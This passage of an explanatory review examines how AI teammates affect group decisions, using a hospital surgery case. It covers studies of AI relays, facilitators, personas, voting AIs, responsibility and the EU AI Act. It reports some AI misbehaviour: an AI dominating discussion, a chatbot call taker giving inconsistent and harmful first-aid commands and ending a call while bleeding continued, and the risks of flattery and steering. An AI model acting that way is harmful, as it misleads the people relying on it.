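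The relay was supposed to protect juniors, but they felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied with it than without AI. Lee and colleagues report that the relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence for this is thin. Juniors typed more characters with the relay (709 on average, compared with 578 without AI) but didn't send more messages, and the difference in characters was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

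Interviews suggest why the relay failed. Some seniors paid little attention to the AI, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the seniors ignored a message containing a junior's own opinion, the junior felt dismissed. The relay had made a sincere objection look like an assigned one. It also gave juniors more to do, since they had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its next turn. One junior thought the AI had made the idea sound too formal.

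Lee and colleagues suggest letting senders check the AI's wording and choose when it posts the message. They also suggest asking every member to reply briefly to an objection before the group decides. Asking for replies might help with any form of dissent, because a team couldn't then ignore an objection without noticing.

Neither experiment shows that the AI improved decisions, because the tasks had no right answers. In the 2026 experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time, and counterarguments did not reliably make juniors feel more influential. The juniors may have been happier with the discussion even though they still lost. The two experiments may also share data. Juniors' safety ratings with counterarguments have the same average and spread in both, and parts of the interviews match almost word for word. It seems wiser to count the benefit of counterarguments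 as one finding from a dozen juniors than as two findings that agree.

A relay would work especially badly for the tablet. If the AI posted "The patient may have taken a blood thinner" as its own remark, the surgeon might search the record, find nothing and conclude that the AI was wrong. Nobody would know to phone the daughter. If the AI instead asked whether anyone had spoken to the family today, the junior doctor would have a chance to mention the tablet herself and say where she heard about it.

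### How much challenge a team will accept

In their 2025 paper on critical thinking, Lee and colleagues propose that an AI has to balance critical thinking against group satisfaction. They expect moderate challenge to improve decisions, which would make people more satisfied and more willing to keep using the AI. They expect too much challenge to overload people and make the discussion unpleasant, so that people ignore the AI and make worse decisions. They state that nobody has tested this model.

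People were more satisfied when GPT-4o objected after every eight messages, while they rated their teamwork lower with the interactive advocate against RiskComp, which could reply to every message that supported RiskComp. These results are consistent with satisfaction falling as challenge increases, but the tasks, models and participants also differed, and neither experiment varied only the amount of challenge. The RiskComp groups also made their best decisions when they were least satisfied with themselves, so dissatisfaction doesn't always mean that an AI has challenged people too much.

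The model also assumes that better decisions make people more satisfied, but that can happen only if they learn that they decided well, and doctors often never find out. But they will remember the argument, and may switch off an AI that makes every meeting unpleasant. A hospital could reduce this conflict by letting the AI object once, to one specific assumption, and requiring the team to answer before moving on.

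### Moderating without taking a side

The most encouraging evidence for neutral moderation comes from Córdova and colleagues, who tested a GPT-5 facilitator with 414 people in groups of three. The facilitator helped more groups solve a hidden profile. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and played devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too early. It could see only what people wrote, not the candidates' ratings.

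The better results are evidence for the facilitator's three methods combined. Nearly everyone saw a summary and most people saw a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't show whether devil's advocacy, or any other single method, helped by itself.

In 46 groups the facilitator wrote to everyone together, and in another 46 it messaged each member privately. Each version led 26 groups to the right answer, compared with 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator. Between them, the members of each group held six private facts about the best candidate. Groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of these facts without a facilitator, 1.9 with the private one and 2.3 with the shared one. Only the increase with the shared facilitator was reliable.

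The private facilitator therefore helped without getting people to reveal many more facts. Córdova and colleagues suggest that it may have helped members give proper weight to facts that contradicted their first preferences. But participants preferred the shared version, and some disliked that each member was getting different messages. In a hospital, private messages could also leave three doctors with different accounts of the same discussion.

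Part of the improvement may come from groups with a facilitator being much more likely to vote unanimously. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so some groups without a facilitator may have had a majority for the right candidate and still counted as wrong. The task was also easier than the hospital case in one respect. Each member's facts initially pointed to a different candidate, which gave them more reason to keep talking than the surgeon and the anaesthetist, who already agree.

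Other experiments have been less encouraging. Córdova and colleagues cite one by Alsobay and colleagues, in which AI facilitation got groups to share more information but didn't reliably make their decisions more accurate. The AI's results also didn't differ significantly from those of participants who acted as facilitators.

Moderation may be harder when people talk face to face. In *Towards Understanding The Impact of Generative AI Agent Roles In Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Mukhopadhyay, Luther and colleagues, 2026), 24 employees of one company solved digital escape-room puzzles in groups of four. Each group had 20 minutes per puzzle and worked once without AI, once with an AI facilitator called Fiona and once with an AI "peer" called Ava. Fiona posted summaries every three minutes, gave time reminders and suggested ways to divide the work. Ava offered ideas without knowing the solution.

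Participants mostly ignored Fiona because its summaries were long and repeated what they had just said. Ava sometimes gave useful hints, but it also distracted people, and some talked less to their teammates because they were busy with it. These findings are preliminary and come from interviews with only six groups. Still, a spoken discussion can easily move on before an AI's summary appears, and the hospital team would have the same problem.

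The clearest warning comes from a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taipei, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making* (Hsu, 2026). Hsu gave hidden-profile tasks to teams of three people and an AI, which communicated through the messaging app LINE. One version of the AI asked questions to draw out facts, another combined the information members had already shared, a third did both, and a fourth was present but didn't intervene.

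Teams whose AI didn't intervene decided most accurately and felt most in control of the decision. The AI that only asked questions got members to reveal more of their private facts, but it made the task more mentally demanding and led to worse decisions. The AI that only integrated information was popular, but it didn't draw out enough new facts to improve the choice. An AI that did both worked better than the separate effects of questioning and integration would suggest, but it was still no better than an AI that didn't intervene.

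Hsu and Córdova may have reached different conclusions because their tasks differed. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so a group that had pooled its facts only had to count. The Taipei task required subjective judgements, which Hsu lists as a limitation. Medical decisions also require judgement, so Hsu's thesis may be more relevant to the hospital, even though it is a single student project. Hsu also notes the influence of members who favoured the right option from the start. An uneven spread of such members could have made one version of the AI look better than another.

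### From sharing facts to using them

A private fact improves a decision only if someone mentions it and the team then uses it:

chance that the fact helps = chance that someone mentions it × chance that the team uses it once mentioned

Suppose that without an AI, a fact has a 30% chance of coming up, and the team uses it 60% of the time when it does. The fact then helps in 18% of discussions. If an AI's questions raise the chance of it coming up to 60%, but also bring up so many other facts that the team uses each one only 25% of the time, the fact helps in just 15% of discussions, and the team decides slightly worse despite sharing far more information.

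To use a fact, members have to believe it, remember it, work out which option it favours and compare it with everything else they know. They may also have to give up an option they have already defended. A question such as "Does anyone know anything else?" doesn't help with any of this. The students who got every fact from the partly informed Alex had the same trouble, since most still missed the best candidate.

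Suppose the hospital's AI asks each doctor what the record leaves out. The surgeon reports that the operating theatre is free until midnight, the anaesthetist that the patient ate at six, and the junior doctor that the patient took a blood thinner. If the AI then asks for more facts, the blood thinner becomes one more item on a list. A better second question would be how the blood thinner changes the risk of operating tonight compared with waiting until it wears off, because someone then has to relate that fact to the decision.

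The AI could then post a short summary that the doctors can correct:

| | Operate tonight | Wait until morning |
|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | Treats the bowel before it can lose its blood supply | Gives the blood thinner time to wear off |
| Main risk | Heavier bleeding | The bowel may get worse overnight |
| Still to check | Can a drug reverse the blood thinner? | How quickly could the team operate if she got worse? |

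The summary should also record that the information about the tablet came from the daughter through the junior doctor, so that someone can phone to confirm the name of the medicine and when it was taken. If the AI wrote only "possible medication issue", the summary would be short but would omit details the decision may depend on. The surgeon should be able to see quickly what the tablet changes and whom to ask about it.

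## The AI's manner, rank and authority in the team

Every question, objection or summary from the AI takes time the doctors could spend listening to one another. How much the AI talks, and how it sounds, can therefore change a discussion even when its advice stays the same. Its official standing and who will answer for a mistake also matter.

### How much the AI talks

*A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) describes an experiment that Nia Nixon's research group at the University of California, Irvine, published in July 2026. The researchers compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team had 18 minutes to discuss, by text, a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and took part as a fellow team member called Clever Lamarr.

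The AI talked more than anyone else but added the least new information. Students in its teams responded to one another less than students in all-human teams did, and they reported less belonging and lower status. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

Part of this difference may come from the number of humans. A student in an all-human team had two other people to talk to, while a student with an AI had only one. The researchers used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but Graffius, a consultant on teamwork, points out that smaller human groups behave differently even so. Adding the AI to teams of three students would have been a fairer test. The researchers also didn't vary how much the AI talked, so it may have talked most in teams whose members were already quiet. Graffius thinks a differently designed AI could plausibly avoid the drawback.

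An AI can also take over a discussion without sending more messages than its teammates. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, asked students to rank 15 items by how much they would help after a crash landing on the Moon or in a frozen wilderness. Thirty-seven teams had three students, and another 37 had two students and GPT-4. The AI didn't send significantly more messages than the students, but its messages were nearly three times as long, even though it had been told to keep them short. They were also more repetitive and contained more of the language people associate with leadership.

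Students who worked with the AI used more social language than students in all-human teams. Choi and colleagues suggest that people took on the social side of the work while the AI did the planning. Their experiment, unlike the July one, found no reliable change in how much students responded to their teammates, though this measure probably included replies to the AI.

Performance can suffer seriously when people have to coordinate quickly. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), teams steered together in virtual reality, each member in a different role. Teams with an AI pilot did worse than all-human teams, especially when the task was hard. The AI talked more often and for longer than its human teammates, who talked less than people in all-human teams. This continued even as people came to think better of the AI, which suggests that an AI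 can disrupt a team even when its teammates like it.

Students in all-human teams also reported learning more from one another, according to the 2026 conference poster *Coordinating Minds*. But working with an AI isn't always a worse experience. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with professionals who develop new products, people who used AI reported more positive emotions, and individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. An AI that people consult when they choose may have fewer drawbacks than one that keeps joining their conversation.

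Limiting the number of messages the AI sends isn't enough, because the messages can be long. If the AI sends 30% of the messages and each is three times as long as a person's, it produces about 56% of the words. In the hospital case, a limit on speaking time would make more sense. In a ten-minute meeting, an AI that talks for one minute leaves each doctor three minutes on average, and the junior doctor needs only a few seconds to mention the tablet.

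### Encouraging and contrary personas

A persona is a consistent style of speaking that a designer gives an AI. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a supportive persona, which encouraged people and looked for agreement, with a contrarian one, which questioned and disagreed. The 905 participants met online in groups of three, some of which included one or two AIs. They spent ten minutes on a survival ranking, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. Nobody told them that a teammate might be an AI, and they were poor at spotting one.

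The contrarian persona made people feel less safe speaking up and lowered the quality of the discussion, as judged by outside raters. The supportive persona improved the discussion without changing how safe people felt. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for each participant's ability to spot an AI. But the hospital's doctors would know from the start that they were talking to an AI, and they might not mind an objection that would upset them if it came from a colleague.

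In a longer study, teams responded better to an AI that challenged them. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams over five weekly sessions and analysed four of the sessions. Every team included an AI running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the software limited to about 30% of the turns. In nine teams, the AI asked "what if" questions when people agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged contributions that others had overlooked, but its instructions barred it from proposing solutions.

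Students rated the supportive AI as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet the teams that had it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, and higher by the end. The AI may gradually have helped them include everyone. They may also have bonded over their annoyance with it, since the teams that found it least helpful improved the most. With only 17 teams, Nixon and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. They also measured how well students thought they were working together, which may have little to do with how good their decisions were.

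Both kinds of AI got higher ratings in sessions where they said more. A designer who relied on such ratings would probably make the AI talk more, even if this left people less time to speak. The hospital should instead record how much each doctor speaks with and without the AI, and whether facts such as the tablet come up.

### How the AI's voice and words shape the discussion

People can pick up an AI's words and priorities even when they don't trust it. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024) gave 20 teams of three or four people a 40-minute puzzle and a voice-only assistant. The assistant was either helpful or wrong, and sounded either human or robotic.

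People were 1.5 times as likely to discuss an object if the assistant had mentioned it, and they began to use the assistant's names for things. When the assistant was wrong, they still adopted its names for minor objects, where its mistakes were less obvious, even though they distrusted it and didn't consider it a real team member.

An assistant that gave wrong information in a robotic voice did surprisingly little harm to the team's shared understanding. Zvelebilova and colleagues think people easily treated it as an outsider, which brought the humans closer together. When the wrong information came in a human-sounding voice, the assistant was harder to dismiss and left teams confused. This is a reason to give an AI a plain voice, but the evidence is weak because only about five teams worked with each combination of voice and information quality.

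In the hospital, an AI that repeatedly mentions the swelling may keep the doctors talking about it, even if they think the AI's recommendation is wrong. If the AI calls the tablet a "possible medication issue", they may start using that vague name too.

### Advising, voting, leading and halting

The hospital could give the AI one of four kinds of authority:

| Authority | What the AI could do | How people could overrule it |
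|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend operating tonight | Choose another option |
| Vote | Cast one vote alongside the three doctors | Outvote it |
| Lead | Run the discussion and tell people what to do | Refuse its instructions |
| Halt | Block the operation until someone confirms the patient's medicines | Confirm them, or record a reason to go ahead |

Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* describes an experiment by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which 175 engineering students each worked through 30 bridge-design problems with two AI teammates. All three proposed a change to the bridge and then voted with equal power, so the two AIs could overrule the student.

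When the AIs outvoted students and the result was good, the students showed no strong negative emotions. But their self-confidence didn't reliably change according to whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own, so being outvoted didn't teach them when to doubt themselves. A single AI that was often wrong made the team perform significantly worse.

One inaccurate voter can erase the benefit of a majority vote. Suppose a doctor and two AIs each choose correctly between two options 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If one of the AIs is right only half the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 80%, the same as the doctor's alone. If the two AIs instead run on the same model and always agree, they outvote the doctor whenever he or she disagrees with them, so the team is exactly as accurate as the model.

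Several AIs can also pressure people without having a vote. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026), a united majority of AIs changed people's opinions fastest on informative tasks. A persistent minority had less influence at first but sometimes led to slower, deeper changes. The hospital should therefore tell its doctors whether three AIs on the screen are three separate sources or one model shown three times.

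An AI that leads has far more influence than one vote would give it, because it decides what people do next. In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) had an early version of ChatGPT play an emergency call taker. One at a time, 25 people without first-aid training found a mannequin bleeding heavily from the shoulder and spoke to the AI for help. Only five controlled the bleeding properly, by covering the wound and keeping firm pressure on it.

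The AI gave a command in 74% of its turns. The callers never gave it a command, and they asked a question in only 11% of their turns. The AI's instructions varied from call to call. It told nearly everyone to press on the wound, but only 72% to keep pressing and 48% to check how bad the bleeding was. It told about half to move the victim's body, which can do harm. One caller reported that the bleeding wasn't slowing. A few turns later, the AI told her to stay on the line until help arrived, and then said goodbye.

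Callers trusted the AI about equally whether they succeeded or failed, with average ratings of 18.0 and 18.6 out of 25. They also thought its instructions were accurate. An untrained person has little to compare an instruction with, so followers' trust is a poor test of an AI leader. Grace and colleagues did not include a group with a human call taker, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have done better.

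An AI built for one emergency can do much better than a general chatbot. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR, which gives instructions for reviving someone whose heart has stopped. It scored 100% on checklists of correct instructions in simulations. When researchers compared it with recordings of real calls, it scored 99% to 100% and outperformed the human dispatchers. The checklists measure whether the instructions were right, and giving the right instructions is easier than getting a frightened bystander to follow them. The researchers designed the tool to support dispatchers and want trials in real emergencies.

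Resuscitation follows a fixed procedure, whereas the hospital team has to weigh uncertain facts that different people hold. *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* concludes from a simulated diabetic emergency that AI isn't ready to lead in such a case. But the study didn't directly test an AI in charge, because the 12 specialists led and the GPT-4 chatbot only supported them.

An AI's authority can also change over time. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* reports that human teammates could stop improving when an AI gradually took more control of the team's shared resources, and could do better when it gradually gave up control. A hospital might therefore let an AI guide new staff closely at first and step back as they gain experience.

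Stopping an operation is safe only if the patient can wait, so an AI with the power to halt one can do harm even though it can't make anyone act. On the earlier figures, a ten-minute halt does one unit of harm to a stable patient and 20 to one who is bleeding heavily. If one halt in 20 prevents an error that would do 100 units of harm, the average benefit is five units per halt, which is enough to justify halting for the stable patient but not for the bleeding one.

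The hospital could let its AI block a non-urgent operation until someone answers a specific question about medicines, and let any doctor in the room lift the block by recording a reason. If only the surgeon could lift it, the junior doctor would have to persuade her before acting on what the daughter said.

Small rules like this can give the AI a rank that nobody intended. Suppose the surgeon needs a senior colleague's approval to reject the AI's recommendation but can dismiss the junior doctor's objection without explanation. The AI then outranks the junior doctor, even though the hospital calls it an adviser. Requiring only a short reply to each would remove that difference. For a decision like tonight's, there is a good case for an AI that advises and can briefly halt a few dangerous actions, but little evidence for one that votes or leads.

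### Who answers for a mistake

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that when a decision goes wrong, people hold a person who works with an AI more responsible than a person who works with another human.

In four experiments, about 1,800 people imagined a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing showed which member had caused it. Participants rated the responsibility of one human member from 0 to 100. The ratings were 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI. In the comparison with the largest difference, the average rose from 51 to 66.

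The same thing happened when participants imagined themselves in the team, although people usually try to avoid blame. Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation is that people thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague, so they held the person working with it more responsible.

The participants judged imagined cases, and a court or hospital inquiry might reason differently. The teams had only one or two humans, so the experiments can't show how people would divide responsibility among three doctors. They also don't compare a person who followed the AI with one who overruled it. That comparison matters for the surgeon because she may follow a recommendation she doubts if she expects more blame for rejecting it.

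A hospital shouldn't hold someone responsible for a decision she had no real chance to change. A surgeon who is responsible for an operation needs time to examine the AI's advice, access to the facts behind it and the power to reject it. If a hospital rule makes the advice hard to reject, the managers who wrote the rule should share the responsibility when the advice is wrong. The record should also show who objected and how the team answered, so that a junior doctor who warned about a tablet doesn't later share the blame for ignoring it.

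### Human oversight under Article 14

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that supply AI systems classed as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

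Awareness of automation bias may not help much. The surgeon could know all about it and still not suspect that the record omits a tablet. Her power to reject the AI's output helps only if something gives her a reason to use it, such as a list of what data the AI lacked.

Article 14 also requires two people to verify a result, but only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can set this rule aside in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases if applying it would be disproportionate.

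If each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second reviewer trusts the first, the figure stays at 20%. Requiring both to confirm also means rejecting more true matches. If each reviewer would reject 10% of them, the independent pair would reject 19%.

The hospital could copy this rule for its riskiest decisions, but it would have to choose the two people carefully. The surgeon and the anaesthetist could check a mistaken AI recommendation separately and both approve it, because they have read the same record. One of the two should be someone who has spoken to the patient or her family.

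Companies don't have to meet these requirements yet, because an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that certain EU safety laws cover.

### Developers' rules and the divided team

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, whether by manipulating users, hiding relevant facts or emphasising one side. The models should not flatter users or change position just to agree with them. If a user seems to be making a mistake, the model should politely point this out and then respect the user's decision.

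Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, similarly asks Claude to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, and to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. Claude should also avoid flattery, be wary of promoting its own views, and help people reason for themselves instead of depending on it.

Both documents support an AI that tells the surgeon plainly why it disagrees and then lets the doctors decide. They are harder to apply when the doctors disagree, because "respect the user's decision" is clear only when there is one user and one decision. If the surgeon wants to operate and the junior doctor wants to wait, the AI can't defer to both.

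Claude's constitution allows for several users, and the organisation that deploys Claude can give them authority over different matters, as it would with human staff. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's above a user's, but this ranking doesn't settle a dispute between two users. With either model, the hospital would have to specify who makes the final decision.

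It would also have to say what that person may not decide. The surgeon may make the final decision about operating, but that shouldn't let her control which facts her colleagues see. If she told the AI to leave the tablet out of its summary, following her instruction would mislead the other two doctors.

Flattery also does more harm in a group. Praising the surgeon's reasoning might seem harmless in private, but in front of the junior doctor it puts the AI on one side of the argument. The person whose point comes last can see even a fair summary as an attempt to steer the group. The AI could lower that risk by listing the facts in a fixed order and letting each doctor correct the wording.

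Helping people think for themselves can also mean different things for different team members. The junior doctor may need time to form a view before she hears the AI's, while the surgeon may want its answer immediately. A general instruction to respect independent judgement doesn't settle whose needs come first, so the hospital has to decide that when it sets the order of the meeting.

Suppose the junior doctor tells the AI about the tablet in a private message and asks it not to tell the surgeon. The AI would have to choose between keeping her confidence and warning the people who are about to operate. The hospital should make that choice in advance by telling all staff that the AI will share with the whole team any fact that affects a patient's safety. The junior doctor would then know, before she typed anything, that the surgeon would hear about the tablet.
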